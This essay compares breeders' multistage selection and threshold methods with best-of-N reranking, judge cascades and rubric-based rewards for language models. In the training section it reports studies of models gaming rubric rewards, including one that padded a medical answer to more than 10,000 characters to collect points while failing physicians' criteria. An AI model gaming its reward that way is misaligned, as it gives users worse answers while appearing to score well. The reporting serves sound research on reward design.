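The number of survivors does not have to be exactly right. With 24 answers and 48 calls, grading six survivors four times each or eight survivors three times each does about as well as grading four survivors six times each. The gain falls noticeably only towards the extremes, to about 1.37 with twelve survivors and 1.30 with two. The developer could also use the saved calls to grade more answers. Grading 36 answers once and the best four another three times also takes 48 calls, and again gains about 1.45. That plan requires generating twelve extra answers, so it makes sense only where generating an answer takes far less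 compute than judging it.

These gains depend on normal distributions and on errors that are independent between readings. Independence is the more doubtful condition for a judge. Six plots in different parts of a field have largely separate errors, but six calls to one judge may repeat the same mistake about an answer. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that varies from call to call.

### Keeping the first score in the second stage

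The second-stage score in the crop example is the average of all seven plots, including the one from the first year. Leaving that plot out would reduce the gain by only about half a percent, because a single plot adds little to six others. The loss is larger when the later measurement is no more precise than the early one.

Suppose a developer keeps one answer in 24 from a large pool, using two judges that each have an accuracy of 0.5 and make independent errors. The first judge grades every answer, and the second grades only the sixth that the first graded highest. The gain is 1.33 if the final choice is based on the equally weighted sum of the two grades, and 1.27 if it is based on the second grade alone. Using the second grade alone gives a smaller gain because it ignores how far each remaining answer cleared the first cutoff.

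Running both judges on every answer would have gained 1.35. The staged version keeps 98 percent of that gain with 28 calls for every 24 answers instead of 48. For a developer already content with the quality of the selection, making fewer calls may be a better reason for staging than any increase in gain.

Young called the practice of carrying earlier scores forward *part and whole* index selection. *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory* (Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa, 2019) explains that the index at each stage includes every trait measured so far, so it is partial until the last stage, when it includes all the traits.

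Developers can go further, because a rejected answer stays in memory and can be reconsidered if the leading answers turn out worse than estimated, whereas a culled bull has been slaughtered. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a procedure with no permanent culling. It starts with an estimate of every candidate's merit and a matrix of the uncertainty in those estimates. At each step it chooses one evaluation that fits the remaining budget, either a rating of one candidate or a comparison of two. It then updates the estimates, which revises the index, and continues until the budget can't cover another evaluation. A candidate drops out only in the sense that measuring it further is no longer worth the budget it would use.

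### How selection narrows the survivors

Candidates selected for a high first score have similar first scores, so that score is less useful for choosing among them. If a breeder keeps the top 10 percent on a score, the intensity i is 1.755 and the cutoff k is 1.282. The variance of the score falls by the fraction u = i(i − k), which is 0.83, leaving 17 percent. The variance of merit falls by much less, because the score explained only part of it. With an accuracy of 0.5, it falls by 0.5² × 0.83, or 21 percent. The accuracy of the first score among the survivors is therefore 0.5 × √(0.17/0.79), or 0.23.

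The same correction works for any pair of variables X and Y after selection on a score W:

**covariance after selection = cov(X, Y) − u × cov(X, W) × cov(Y, W) / var(W)**

Cochran gave this adjustment in 1951, and Cunningham applied it to multistage indices in 1975. A breeder can use it to update the matrices P and G before calculating the expected gain from a second stage.

It also shows how a developer can underrate a second judge. Suppose both judges have an accuracy of 0.5 in the full pool and their errors are independent. Among the 10 percent of answers that survive the first judge, the second judge's accuracy is 0.46, because the survivors differ less in merit. The fall is larger when both judges are good. If both have an accuracy of 0.8 in the full pool, the second judge's accuracy among the survivors is 0.67. A developer who compares that 0.67 with the first judge's 0.8 on all answers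 will wrongly conclude that the expensive second judge is worse.

Testing both judges on the survivors causes the opposite mistake. The two judges with accuracies of 0.5 would appear to have accuracies of 0.23 and 0.46, and the developer might drop the first grade from the final index because it looks nearly useless. But the correct weights for combining the grades have not changed, because selecting on the first grade affects which pairs of grades remain, not the expected merit of an answer with a given pair. The safest course is to run both judges on a random sample of all answers, including the rejected ones, and estimate the accuracies and weights from that sample.

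### More than two stages

The simplest way to predict the gain from several stages is to treat each one as a fresh selection. The breeder computes the gain from the first stage, adjusts the variances with Cunningham's method, computes the gain from the second stage as if the survivors again followed a normal distribution, and adds the two gains. In the crop example this gives 0.750 + 0.899, which equals Cochran's 1.649. Without the assumption that the survivors are normally distributed, the two-stage formula gives 1.653.

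The survivors are not normally distributed, because the first cutoff has removed one side of the distribution. In 1964, Young calculated the exact intensities for two stages from the truncated bivariate normal distribution and drew charts that breeders could use to find the best pair of cutoffs. In 1983, Saxton compared the shortcut with exact values. It worked well when the correlation between the indices at the two stages was below 0.6, but its accuracy fell rapidly above that. The crop example has a correlation of 0.598, just below this limit, and the error is only 0.2 percent. Higher correlations are common in practice, because the second index includes the first score and may add little to it.

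With more than two stages, exact calculation requires numerical integration with one dimension per stage, which was a serious obstacle for breeders at the time. *Multistage selection for genetic gain by orthogonal transformation* (Xu and Muir, 1991) avoids this by transforming the measurements so that the scores at different stages are uncorrelated. The cutoffs then have explicit solutions for any number of stages. The method's gain ranged from 87 percent to more than 300 percent of the gain from ordinary independent culling. In 1992, Xu and Muir extended the method from single traits to an index at each stage.

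In the crop example, this convenience reduces the gain by 3 percent compared with the optimum index. To make the second-stage index uncorrelated with the first year's score, the breeder has to subtract a quarter of that score from the second year's average, which gives an accuracy of 0.671 instead of 0.837. The two stages are now independent, so the total gain is 0.5 × 1.499 for the best sixth plus 0.671 × 1.271 for the best quarter of those, or 1.60. The subtraction removes the information about how far each survivor was above the first cutoff, which a part and whole index carries forward.

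In *Optimising multistage dairy cattle breeding schemes including genomic selection*, Börner and Reinsch object that decorrelated indices lower the gain "to an unforeseeable extent", and they use a grid search to find the best plan. Cerón-Rojas and colleagues compared optimum and decorrelated indices on one real and one simulated dataset, each with four traits, and recommend the optimum index. Decorrelation was originally used to make an explicit solution possible, but that is now largely unnecessary because a developer with recorded scores can simulate a million candidates through any sequence of cutoffs in seconds.

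### What counts as a fair comparison

Selecting in stages is meant to make better use of a budget, so a test of it has to hold the budget fixed. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* (Marulanda, Mi and colleagues, 2021) gives every breeding strategy a budget equivalent to 10,000 field plots, which has to cover producing lines, genotyping them, making hybrid seed and growing trials. For each strategy, a grid search finds the numbers of lines, locations and testers that maximize the gain, calculated with Cochran's formula. The paper then compares the strategies at these best settings.

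They mainly compare two stages of field trials with a plan that replaces the first stage with genomic selection, which predicts breeding value from DNA. The genomic plan gained more per year in every scenario, including those where the prediction's accuracy was as low as 0.1. Part of that advantage comes from its shorter breeding cycle, since they divide the gain by the cycle's length. They also assume that the prediction model already exists and costs the programme nothing extra. AI studies commonly make the same assumption when they count the compute used to run a reward model but not to train it.

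### Cheap filters and costly judges

Several AI systems from 2025 and 2026 select in stages, as breeders do. *CoBa* (2026) samples sixteen answers and grades all of them with an 8-billion-parameter judge. It picks the best using those grades and how often the same final answer recurs, then sends only those to a 14-billion-parameter verifier. The judge and the verifier both belong to the Qwen3 family, as do two of the three models that write the answers, so the stages may well share errors.

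Other systems reduce the number of comparisons. A judge that compares answers two at a time needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair among sixteen candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) first compares neighboring candidates around a ring, ranks them by the results, and then uses the top k as fixed opponents for the rest. For N candidates, the number of comparisons then grows with N × k instead of N², or roughly 48 for sixteen candidates and three opponents. Choosing the opponents at random would waste comparisons on clearly weak candidates.

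*Flash-BoN* (2026) tested several ways of choosing among drafts from image and video generators. Scoring each draft separately, discarding the worst and comparing the survivors in pairs did consistently better than procedures that used only one kind of judgement. A knockout tournament needed very little computation but was fragile, because a single wrong judgement in an early round can eliminate the best candidate. The main results, however, come from the most thorough of five verification budgets, which compares every pair of survivors. They therefore support the claim that the two kinds of judgement complement each other more strongly than the claim that staging is the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

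For programs, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, report both accuracy and speed. They drew 128 programs for each problem and measured how often the top-ranked one among 64 was correct. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their main results with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model were as follows:

| Procedure | Correct choice (percent) | Programs checked per second |
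|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 6.3 | 23 |
| First ten tests, then the most frequent program | 17.1 | 121 |
| First ten tests, then reward model | 18.1 | 66 |
| Full test suite | 20.7 | 3 |

Staging is clearly more accurate and faster than using the reward model alone. Most of the improvement came from the filter, which removed at least 90 percent of the programs, including many that the reward model had ranked in the middle or higher. After the ten tests, choosing with the reward model was one percentage point more accurate than taking the most frequent program, but it nearly halved the speed. On HumanEval, a set of easier programming tasks, using the reward model lowered the share of correct choices from 92.5 to 90.1 percent.

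This filter also rejects a correct program only when the program times out, because a program that fails a test is wrong. In breeding, by contrast, selecting on a single plot with an accuracy of 0.5 rejects many good varieties. Filters that catch little can take more time than they save. Checking programs for style errors removed only 2.6 percent of them on average, and the check took longer than the reward model would have needed to score the removed programs.

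Orlanski and colleagues map which combinations of accuracy and speed are attainable on hardware that costs roughly the same to rent. They do not hold compute equal, which was not their aim, so their table doesn't show what the full test suite would achieve with the staged procedure's budget, or how many more programs the staged procedure could have examined in the time the full suite takes.

A closer parallel to Cochran's trial is choosing among adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a language model for a task. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) selects them by successive halving, in which every adapter answers a few validation questions, the weakest drop out, and the survivors answer more. The adapters correspond to varieties and the questions to plots. Successive halving matched the performance of testing all adapters equally, with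 less than half as many evaluations per adapter. This comparison does count effort in a single unit, the evaluation, but it measures the effort saved by staging when performance is equal. Cochran held effort equal and measured the gain from staging.

### Spending more on some prompts than on others

A fixed plan such as "24 answers, four survivors" treats all prompts alike, but an easy prompt may need one answer and a hard one hundreds. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies this problem for tasks where a costly verifier can establish that an answer is right. Generating an answer and scoring it with a reward model costs c_rew, and each verifier call costs c_ver. The developer continues until the verifier accepts an answer.

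If the developer knows the probability h(r) that an answer with reward score r is right, the cheapest policy is a single threshold. It verifies an answer if h(r) exceeds τ and otherwise discards it and draws again, where τ solves

**c_ver × average of max(h(r) − τ, 0) = τ × c_rew**

and the expected total cost is c_ver/τ. The threshold is the point at which verifying the answer in hand is worth exactly as much as discarding it and starting afresh.

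For example, suppose drawing an answer costs $1 and verifying one costs $10. One answer in ten gets a high reward score. Half of those are right, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The equation gives τ = 0.25, so the developer verifies only the high scorers. On average, they draw 20 answers and verify two to find a right one, for a total of $40. Verifying every answer would cost about $162.

In practice, h differs between prompts and nobody knows it in advance. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive policy that assumes only that a higher reward score never means a lower chance of being right. In rounds of increasing cost, the policy draws new answers, adds them to the pool of unverified ones, and verifies the highest-scoring answers in the whole pool, so a good answer that narrowly missed verification in one round can still be verified in a later one. They prove that the policy's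 expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy for a developer who knows h. That factor is too large to be useful in practice, but the bound holds for every prompt, however easy or hard.

Their experiments do compare policies at equal average compute. On 27 problems from a mathematics competition, the adaptive policy always found a right answer, while the best fixed plan succeeded in 74.4 percent of trials. On 83 programming problems, the fixed plan succeeded 88 percent of the time. In the mathematics test, both policies used almost the same average number of answers and verifications per problem, about 270 and 155. The whole difference came from the adaptive policy using few of them on easy problems and many on hard ones.

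There are two reasons for caution. First, the test included only the 27 of 60 competition problems for which at least one of 512 sampled answers was right. On the other 33, the adaptive policy would have kept using compute until someone stopped it, so the compute it saves over a fixed plan would shrink or disappear in a realistic mix of prompts. Second, Dughmi and colleagues assumed that verifying an answer takes ten times as much compute as generating one, though they also tried ratios from 1 to 30. In the mathematics test, the verifier compares the final answer with the published one, which takes almost no compute.

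The best way to divide judge calls among answers also depends on the goal. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a fixed number of repeated calls to minimise the largest error in any estimated score. This gives more calls to the answers whose grades vary most, even if they are plainly bad. A developer who only wants the best answer would do better to skip the bad ones and use those calls on close contenders.

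### Choosing the thresholds together

The best cutoff for the first stage depends on the later stages. In Cochran's trial, keeping a sixth of the varieties is a good choice because the second year has enough plots to test each survivor six times. Cotterill and James (1981), in *Optimising two-stage independent culling selection in tree and animal breeding*, worked out this dependence for breeders who select first on an individual's own performance and then on its progeny. The expected gain, and therefore the best proportion to select at each stage, depends on how many progeny the breeder has room to test, as well as on the heritabilities and genetic correlations.

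AI developers have mostly studied selection in stages through cascades, in which a small model handles easy cases and passes uncertain ones to a large model. Best-of-N instead passes on the promising candidates and drops the rest, but the cutoffs interact in the same way. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested such cascades on 2,100 decisions about whether students' explanations met a grading criterion. The small model output its confidence in each decision, and the cascade sent decisions below a confidence threshold to the large model. The best cascade cost 76 percent less than the large model alone. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.802, compared with 0.819 for the large model.

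The small model alone already reached 0.783, so the cascade closed about half of the gap between the small and large models. Burleigh also picked the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model, so the small remaining difference is partly a result of that rule. Like staged selection, the cascade depends on an informative first score. One of the three small models produced almost the same confidence score for every decision, and no threshold could bring its cascade up to the large model's accuracy.

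When a process has two thresholds, setting each one separately will generally miss the cheapest combination. In *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a small model first decides from short extracts whether a document meets a condition, such as a review mentioning a billing problem. If its confidence is too low, it reads the full document, and if its confidence is still too low, a large model decides. If the three steps cost 1, 3 and 20, for example, a single document costs 1, 4 or 24 depending on where the two thresholds lie. Relaxing the first threshold saves money on later steps but uses up part of the permitted error, and tightening the second can compensate.

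He and colleagues search a grid of up to 2,048 threshold pairs and choose the cheapest one that passes a statistical test of its error on a sample labelled by the large model. Averaged over 13 tasks, their system was right on 93.8 percent of documents, compared with 90.0 percent for the best earlier system, and it sent 14.6 percent to the large model. They acknowledge that the systems were not matched in accuracy and that their cost totals still need checking. The systems also differ in how they extract evidence and measure confidence, so the result can't be credited to the joint search.

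The search itself takes little compute because changing a threshold does not require running any model again. He and colleagues store the small model's second decision for every document that any first threshold they are considering could send to that step, then replay the cascade from the stored results. A developer can tune a best-of-N pipeline in the same way, but has to run the compute-intensive judge on all the answers to a sample of prompts. Otherwise, answers removed by one cutoff would have no grades when the developer tests a more lenient one.

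## The case for a separate minimum on each score

Staging saves money by measuring fewer candidates, but breeders also set minimums on scores they already have. A wheat breeder who knows the yield and rust resistance of every line may still reject any line below a certain resistance. A developer may reject any answer that a safety model rates below a certain level, however helpful it is. Such minimums can be consistent with Cochran's theorem that no rule beats ranking by expected merit. The theorem doesn't specify how merit is defined, and sometimes the definition includes a minimum.

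### When true merit has a floor

An index that adds up scores assumes that more of one quality makes up for less of another. More milk can make up for lower fertility in this way, because both bring in money. But high yield may not make up for poor rust resistance, because where rust kills susceptible wheat, a susceptible line yields nothing, however much it yielded in a rust-free trial. Similarly, clear prose doesn't make dangerous medical advice safer.

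Suppose a safe answer is worth its usefulness u, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a dangerous answer costs 20 points however useful it looks. If usefulness and safety are independent, u is the expected usefulness given the scores, and p is the probability that the answer is safe, then expected merit is

**m = p × u − 20 × (1 − p)**

With a cutoff of 6, the best rule keeps an answer if its usefulness u is at least (6 + 20(1 − p))/p, where p is the probability that the answer is safe. An answer that is certainly safe needs a usefulness of 6. At p = 0.95 it needs 7.4, and at p = 0.90 it needs 8.9. Below p = 0.867, even a usefulness of 10 is not enough. The best region under Cochran's theorem therefore has a minimum for usefulness and a minimum for the probability of safety, with a curve joining them.

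The curve is short if the safety score is accurate. In this example, safety is normally distributed, and answers more than one standard deviation below average are dangerous. If the safety score has a correlation of 0.99 with actual safety, the required usefulness falls from 10 to 6.3 as the score rises from −0.85 to −0.68, so two thresholds describe the region almost exactly. With a correlation of 0.6, the same fall occurs as the score rises from −0.19 to 1.43. No pair of thresholds fits that region well, and the developer gets better results by requiring more usefulness as safety becomes more doubtful. In both cases the minimum safety score is above the true floor of −1, because an answer that scores exactly −1 is too likely to be dangerous.

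The argument for minimums therefore applies to linear indices, which trade one quality for another at a fixed rate, but not to ranking by expected merit. Gibson and Kennedy (1990), in *The use of constrained selection indexes in breeding for economic merit*, defend the linear index even where economic values are nonlinear. They argue that an index with first-order weights comes very close to the best economic response. A first-order weight is the slope of merit at the herd's present average, so it works well when that slope changes only gradually across the candidates. In the safety example, merit drops by at least 20 points at a single level of safety, and the slope at the average does not reflect that drop.

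### Wildly wrong scores

Minimums also limit the damage from one very wrong score. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 6.0, −0.5 and −0.5, and answer B scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. An equally weighted index ranks A above B, by 1.67 to 1.10, even if the 6.0 is a mistake. A minimum of 0 on every score rejects A, however high its first score is. Under independent culling, an error that inflates one score can only help a candidate pass the minimum on that score.

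Separate minimums protect against scores that are too high, but they also reject an excellent answer if one of its scores is far too low. In best-of-N, that mistake usually does little harm. Among sixteen answers, the highest score is on average 0.48 standard deviations above the second highest, so with an accuracy of 0.5, losing the top answer reduces merit by about 0.24 standard deviations. Choosing a bad answer because of one inflated score can reduce merit much more, especially when errors have heavy tails.

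A developer can give an index similar protection by capping the individual scores before adding them. With caps at 2 standard deviations above and below the average, A's index falls to 0.33 and B wins. Capping also prevents one very low score from deciding the outcome by itself, as it can under culling.

### The weights hidden in the minimums

The best minimums depend on the weight given to each trait, even though minimums appeal to people who don't want to assign those weights. Raising one minimum slightly and lowering another to keep the same share of candidates replaces those just above the first minimum with those just below the second. If the two groups differ in average merit, which depends on the weights, the breeder can gain by moving the minimums one way or the other. At the best minimums, the borderline candidates on each score therefore have the same average merit.

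For two independent scores that each predict a different trait, this condition has a simple form. Let w₁ and w₂ be the merit that one standard deviation of each score predicts, which includes the trait's economic value. Let e(k) be the average amount by which passing candidates exceed a minimum of k. Candidates exactly at the first minimum have an average merit of w₁k₁ + w₂(k₂ + e(k₂)), and those at the second have w₂k₂ + w₁(k₁ + e(k₁)). Setting the two equal gives

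**w₁ e(k₁) = w₂ e(k₂)**

If the breeder keeps 10 percent of candidates and weights the two scores equally, both minimums are 0.48 standard deviations above average, and 32 percent of candidates meet each one. If the first score has twice the weight of the second, its minimum rises to 1.07 standard deviations above average, which 14 percent meet, and the second score's minimum falls to 0.53 standard deviations below average, which 70 percent meet.

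The equation can also be used to find the relative weights that a pair of minimums implies. If merit is additive, keeping the top 20 percent for helpfulness and rejecting only the bottom 20 percent for correctness is the best choice of minimums only when a standard deviation of the helpfulness score matters 2.1 times as much as one of the correctness score. A developer who sets these minimums may nevertheless think of correctness as the essential quality.

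### Good candidates that fail one minimum

With many scores, each minimum has to be lenient or very few answers will pass them all. To keep one answer in sixteen using five independent scores and equal minimums, each minimum must pass 57 percent of answers, which puts it 0.19 standard deviations below average. An answer that scores 0.1 standard deviations below average on all five then passes, while one that scores 2.0 above average on four and 0.3 below on the fifth fails.

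Noise makes this worse. Suppose an answer's true quality is half a standard deviation above the minimum, and the score's error has the same standard deviation as quality. The answer then fails 31 percent of the time. With five such minimums and independent errors, it fails at least one 84 percent of the time, even though its true quality is above all five. In an index, the five errors would partly cancel.

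Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that when the selected fraction is fixed, more noise of the same kind never raises the average quality of the selected group. When the threshold is fixed instead, more noise can raise that average even as the total loss from mistakes grows. With independent normal errors, this happens if the threshold would pass more than about 80 percent of candidates without noise. Noise then removes more candidates from just above the threshold than it lets in from below, and many of those it removes are worse than the group's average. A filter meant to remove only the worst answers uses such a threshold, so a developer who tests it by the average quality of the answers it keeps may prefer the noisier version.

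Lu and Smits weight each mistake by the distance between the candidate's true value and the threshold, so mistakes about borderline candidates count for little. This is right when selecting on a single quality. With several qualities, an answer barely above the safety minimum may be the most useful of all, and rejecting it by chance is then a serious mistake.

### Ranking by the lowest score

A developer with several reward models can choose the answer whose lowest score is highest. This is the same as independent culling with one minimum for every score, raised until one answer is left. An answer passes exactly when its lowest score meets the minimum, so raising the minimum eliminates answers in order of their lowest scores.

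Minimum-ranking always returns one of the sixteen answers, even if all of them are dangerous. A fixed floor can reject all sixteen, in which case the developer must draw more answers or decline to give one.

Setting the same minimum on every score makes sense only if the scores share a scale, and raw reward-model outputs generally don't. For example, adding a constant to all of a Bradley-Terry model's outputs leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. Suppose two such models give answer A scores of 2.0 and 0.5 and answer B scores of 1.0 and 1.2. B has the higher lowest score, 1.0 to 0.5, so it wins. Adding 1 to all of the second model's outputs makes A win, 1.5 to 1.0. The sum favours A by 0.3 in both cases, because the constant raises both answers' sums equally. A change of units, such as doubling one model's outputs, can alter the ranking by lowest score or by sum, but in an index the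 developer can undo it by halving that model's weight.

Developers can standardise each model's scores within a prompt by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Ranking answers by their lowest standardised score then gives an accurate model and a noisy one equal influence. Converting each score to the merit it predicts doesn't solve this, because it pulls the noisy model's scores towards the average. If two models have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, an answer 2 standard deviations above average on both has predicted merits of 1.8 and 1.0. The noisier model gives the lower figure, so it decides the ranking among the best answers.

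Standardising also removes the absolute level that a floor needs, since the least dangerous of sixteen dangerous answers gets a high standardised score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a compromise to train a model that answers questions about images. They stretch the scores on each criterion across a group of responses, because a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. The stretched scores run from 0 to 1 if some responses exceed a pass mark and others fall below it, and from 0.5 to 1 if all exceed it. If all fall below it, the scores run only from 0 to 0.5, so the best response does not look like a success.

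### Holding one trait fixed

Breeders who distrust both free trade-offs and hard minimums have a third option. In 1959 Kempthorne and Nordskog showed how to build an index that improves some traits while leaving the average of others unchanged. In the notation of the Smith-Hazel equations, let C contain the columns of G for the traits to hold fixed. C′b is then the list of covariances between the index and those traits' breeding values (the prime turns columns into rows). The breeder still minimises the average squared gap between merit and the index, but keeps those covariances at zero:

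**minimise b′P b − 2 b′G a, subject to C′b = 0**

Introducing a Lagrange multiplier for each fixed trait, and collecting the multipliers in a list v, gives the solution

**P b = G a − C v, where v = (C′P⁻¹C)⁻¹ C′P⁻¹G a**

Since C consists of columns of G, subtracting C v has the same effect as lowering each fixed trait's economic value by its multiplier. The restricted index is therefore an ordinary index with different economic values. Gibson and Kennedy show that every constrained index implies a set of linear economic weights. If the breeder knows the true linear values, the unrestricted index is best by definition, and a constraint will usually make it worse.

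In van der Werf's cattle example, the index for weight alone raises weight by 6.93 kg and daily feed intake by 0.40 kg. An index that holds feed intake fixed has coefficients in the ratio 1 to −5.38 and raises weight by only 4.76 kg. The multiplier is 9.2, so this index is right when a kilogram of daily feed costs as much as 9.2 kg of weight is worth. Van der Werf considers a feed cost equal to half a kilogram of weight realistic, and at that cost the restriction gives up 29 percent of the gain in merit.

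For Pesek and Baker's index, published in 1969, the breeder puts the desired gains in a list d. The gain in each trait is proportional to its entry in G′b divided by the index's standard deviation, so the breeder fixes G′b and makes the variance as small as possible:

**minimise b′P b, subject to G′b = d, which gives b = P⁻¹G (G′P⁻¹G)⁻¹ d**

Only the ratio of the desired gains matters, because accuracy and selection intensity determine their size. If the cattle breeder asks for 20 kg of weight per kilogram of feed intake, the index increases weight by 6.87 kg and feed intake by 0.34 kg, and the weight gain is less than 1 percent below the best possible. Choosing a ratio close to the one the unrestricted index would produce sacrifices little gain, while allowing no change in a trait sacrifices a lot.

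The method is still in use. Excellence in Breeding's *Desired gains index with BLUEs* (2023) teaches it to plant breeders, using estimates of each line's performance rather than uncorrected field records, and describes software for adjusting the desired gains. Gibson and Kennedy argue that breeders should avoid constrained indices altogether for economic selection, because they can always estimate economic values and test how much errors in them matter. Their argument is harder for a developer to accept, because correctness has no market price.

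A developer is also unlikely to want correctness to stay exactly where it is. The constraint in Rao's *Problems of selection with restrictions* (1962) is more suitable. His index has the highest possible correlation with one quality among indices whose correlations with the others are not negative. This constraint changes the selection only when selecting for helpfulness alone would lower correctness.

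All these constraints apply to averages, so an index that holds average safety fixed can still select a dangerous answer if safer choices on other prompts balance it. A restricted index therefore cannot replace a minimum for a quality that every answer must have enough of. Independent culling does apply a minimum to every candidate, but as Cerón-Rojas and colleagues point out, it cannot constrain the gain in each trait.

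### Vetoes and constraints in training

The same choice arises when developers train a language model against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model checks in each response. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts. Badly chosen weights affect only which answer the developer picks in reranking, but in training the model can learn to produce answers that exploit them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this with medical questions and a 4-billion-parameter model. Its two measures are coverage, which resembles the training reward, and appropriateness, which a separate judge model grades using physicians' criteria that played no part in training. One such criterion is that the answer must not bury an emergency referral in other text. The experiment compares several ways of turning the criteria into a reward:

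| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure clause | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit allowed | 36.3 | 35.1 |

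Under the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. Editing the untrained model's answers to name one more relevant item raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The model earns a group's reward only if it meets every criterion in the group. If a group has three criteria and the model meets two of them independently with probability 0.2 each, meeting the third adds 4 percent of the group's weight to the expected reward. If those probabilities are 0.9, it adds 81 percent. The model therefore gains more by completing a nearly complete group than by meeting isolated criteria.

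These results support non-compensatory rewards more than hard minimums. Partial credit within groups and a single overall grade both did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. No version restored the untrained model's appropriateness, partly because points still add up across groups. In writing tasks, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so compensation does no visible harm there.

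Other methods differ in how much of the reward a violation cancels. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, gives a penalty score to the dimension in which an agent breaks a non-negotiable rule, then averages it with the other dimensions, so high scores elsewhere can offset the penalty. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria when a response contains a confirmed error of a listed kind. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the zero-reward rule.

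A constraint on the average is the training counterpart of a restricted index. The developer maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm, and raises a penalty λ on harm while average harm exceeds the limit. At any given λ, the reward is helpfulness minus λ times harm. Because this is a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can still outweigh a response's harm, whereas a veto rejects any response that is too harmful, however helpful it is.

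Vetoes can leave a model with little to learn from. Many training methods compare several responses to one prompt and learn only from differences in their rewards. If every response fails the veto, all get zero and there are no differences to learn from. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) defends weighted sums on this ground, arguing that early in training a response that meets one of three criteria should rank above one that meets none. It adds that independent errors in judging the criteria average out in a sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this problem when it merged all criteria into one group. In about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses, every response then received the same reward, and coverage fell to 33.5, although appropriateness held at 36.9.

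A veto also rejects good responses when its rule is mistaken. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds rules during training whenever a judge finds that the model is exploiting the rubric. When the model answered a request for a sports broadcast script with Python code, for example, the judge added a rule that the script must be a broadcast. The reward is the average over all criteria, or zero if the response breaks any added rule. When the judge compared responses to a strong reference answer, this veto led to a score of 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 80.8 when the added rules were averaged in with the other criteria.

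Without the reference answer, human reviewers agreed with the judge's decisions 67 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. The model trained with those vetoes scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 for the model from ordinary rubric training without vetoes. It still did better than that model on Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended requests.

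## How much do thresholds lose in practice?

If more of one quality can make up for less of another, separate minimums can do no better than an index. Breeders first calculated the shortfall in 1942. Their comparisons assume that every candidate already has every score, so they leave out the savings from staged selection.

### One round of selection

Hazel and Lush made the first comparison, for n traits that are uncorrelated, equally important and recorded with equal accuracy. Young restates their results in terms of λ, the merit that one standard deviation of a score predicts. If I is the selection intensity for the overall selected fraction p, the gains in one generation are:

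- **Tandem selection** uses one score and gains λI.
- **Index selection** adds up n independent scores. Their sum has a standard deviation √n times that of one score, so the gain is √n × λI.
- **Independent culling** has to pass a fraction p^(1/n) on each score. If i is the intensity for that larger fraction, each trait gains λi and the total is n × λi.

In a reranking, tandem selection amounts to using one score and ignoring the rest. For the best sixteenth of a large population, the formulas give these gains:

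| Number of scores | Share that each minimum passes | Index gain (one score = 1) | Culling gain (one score = 1) | Lead of index over culling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1.41 | 1.29 | 9% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.73 | 1.48 | 17% |
| 5 | 57% | 2.24 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 10 | 76% | 3.16 | 2.09 | 51% |

With two scores, culling captures about 70 percent of the benefit of the second score. With ten, it captures only half of what the other nine could add, because each minimum has to be set very low.

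Young extended the comparison to two traits of unequal importance, where importance means λ. A score can therefore be unimportant because its trait has little value or because the score is inaccurate. He used the best possible minimums in each case and found these leads for the index:

| Importance of first trait relative to second | 80% kept | 50% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept | 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
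| 1 | 19% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 11% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Young's formula gives 21 and 16 percent for the first two figures in the top row, so his hand calculations were slightly off, but the pattern is right.

The lead shrinks under strong selection because the two methods then have more similar requirements. When a breeder keeps 80 percent of candidates using equal minimums on the two scores, 94 percent of the rejected candidates fail on only one score. Many of them do well enough on the other score to clear the index cutoff easily. When the breeder keeps only 5 percent, few candidates clear the index cutoff without being good on both scores.

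However, the index's lead shrinks only as a percentage. If the scores are perfectly accurate, the lead grows from 0.06 standard deviations of merit when the breeder keeps 80 percent to 0.17 when the breeder keeps 5 percent. The percentage falls because the total gain from the index grows faster, from 0.35 to 2.06.

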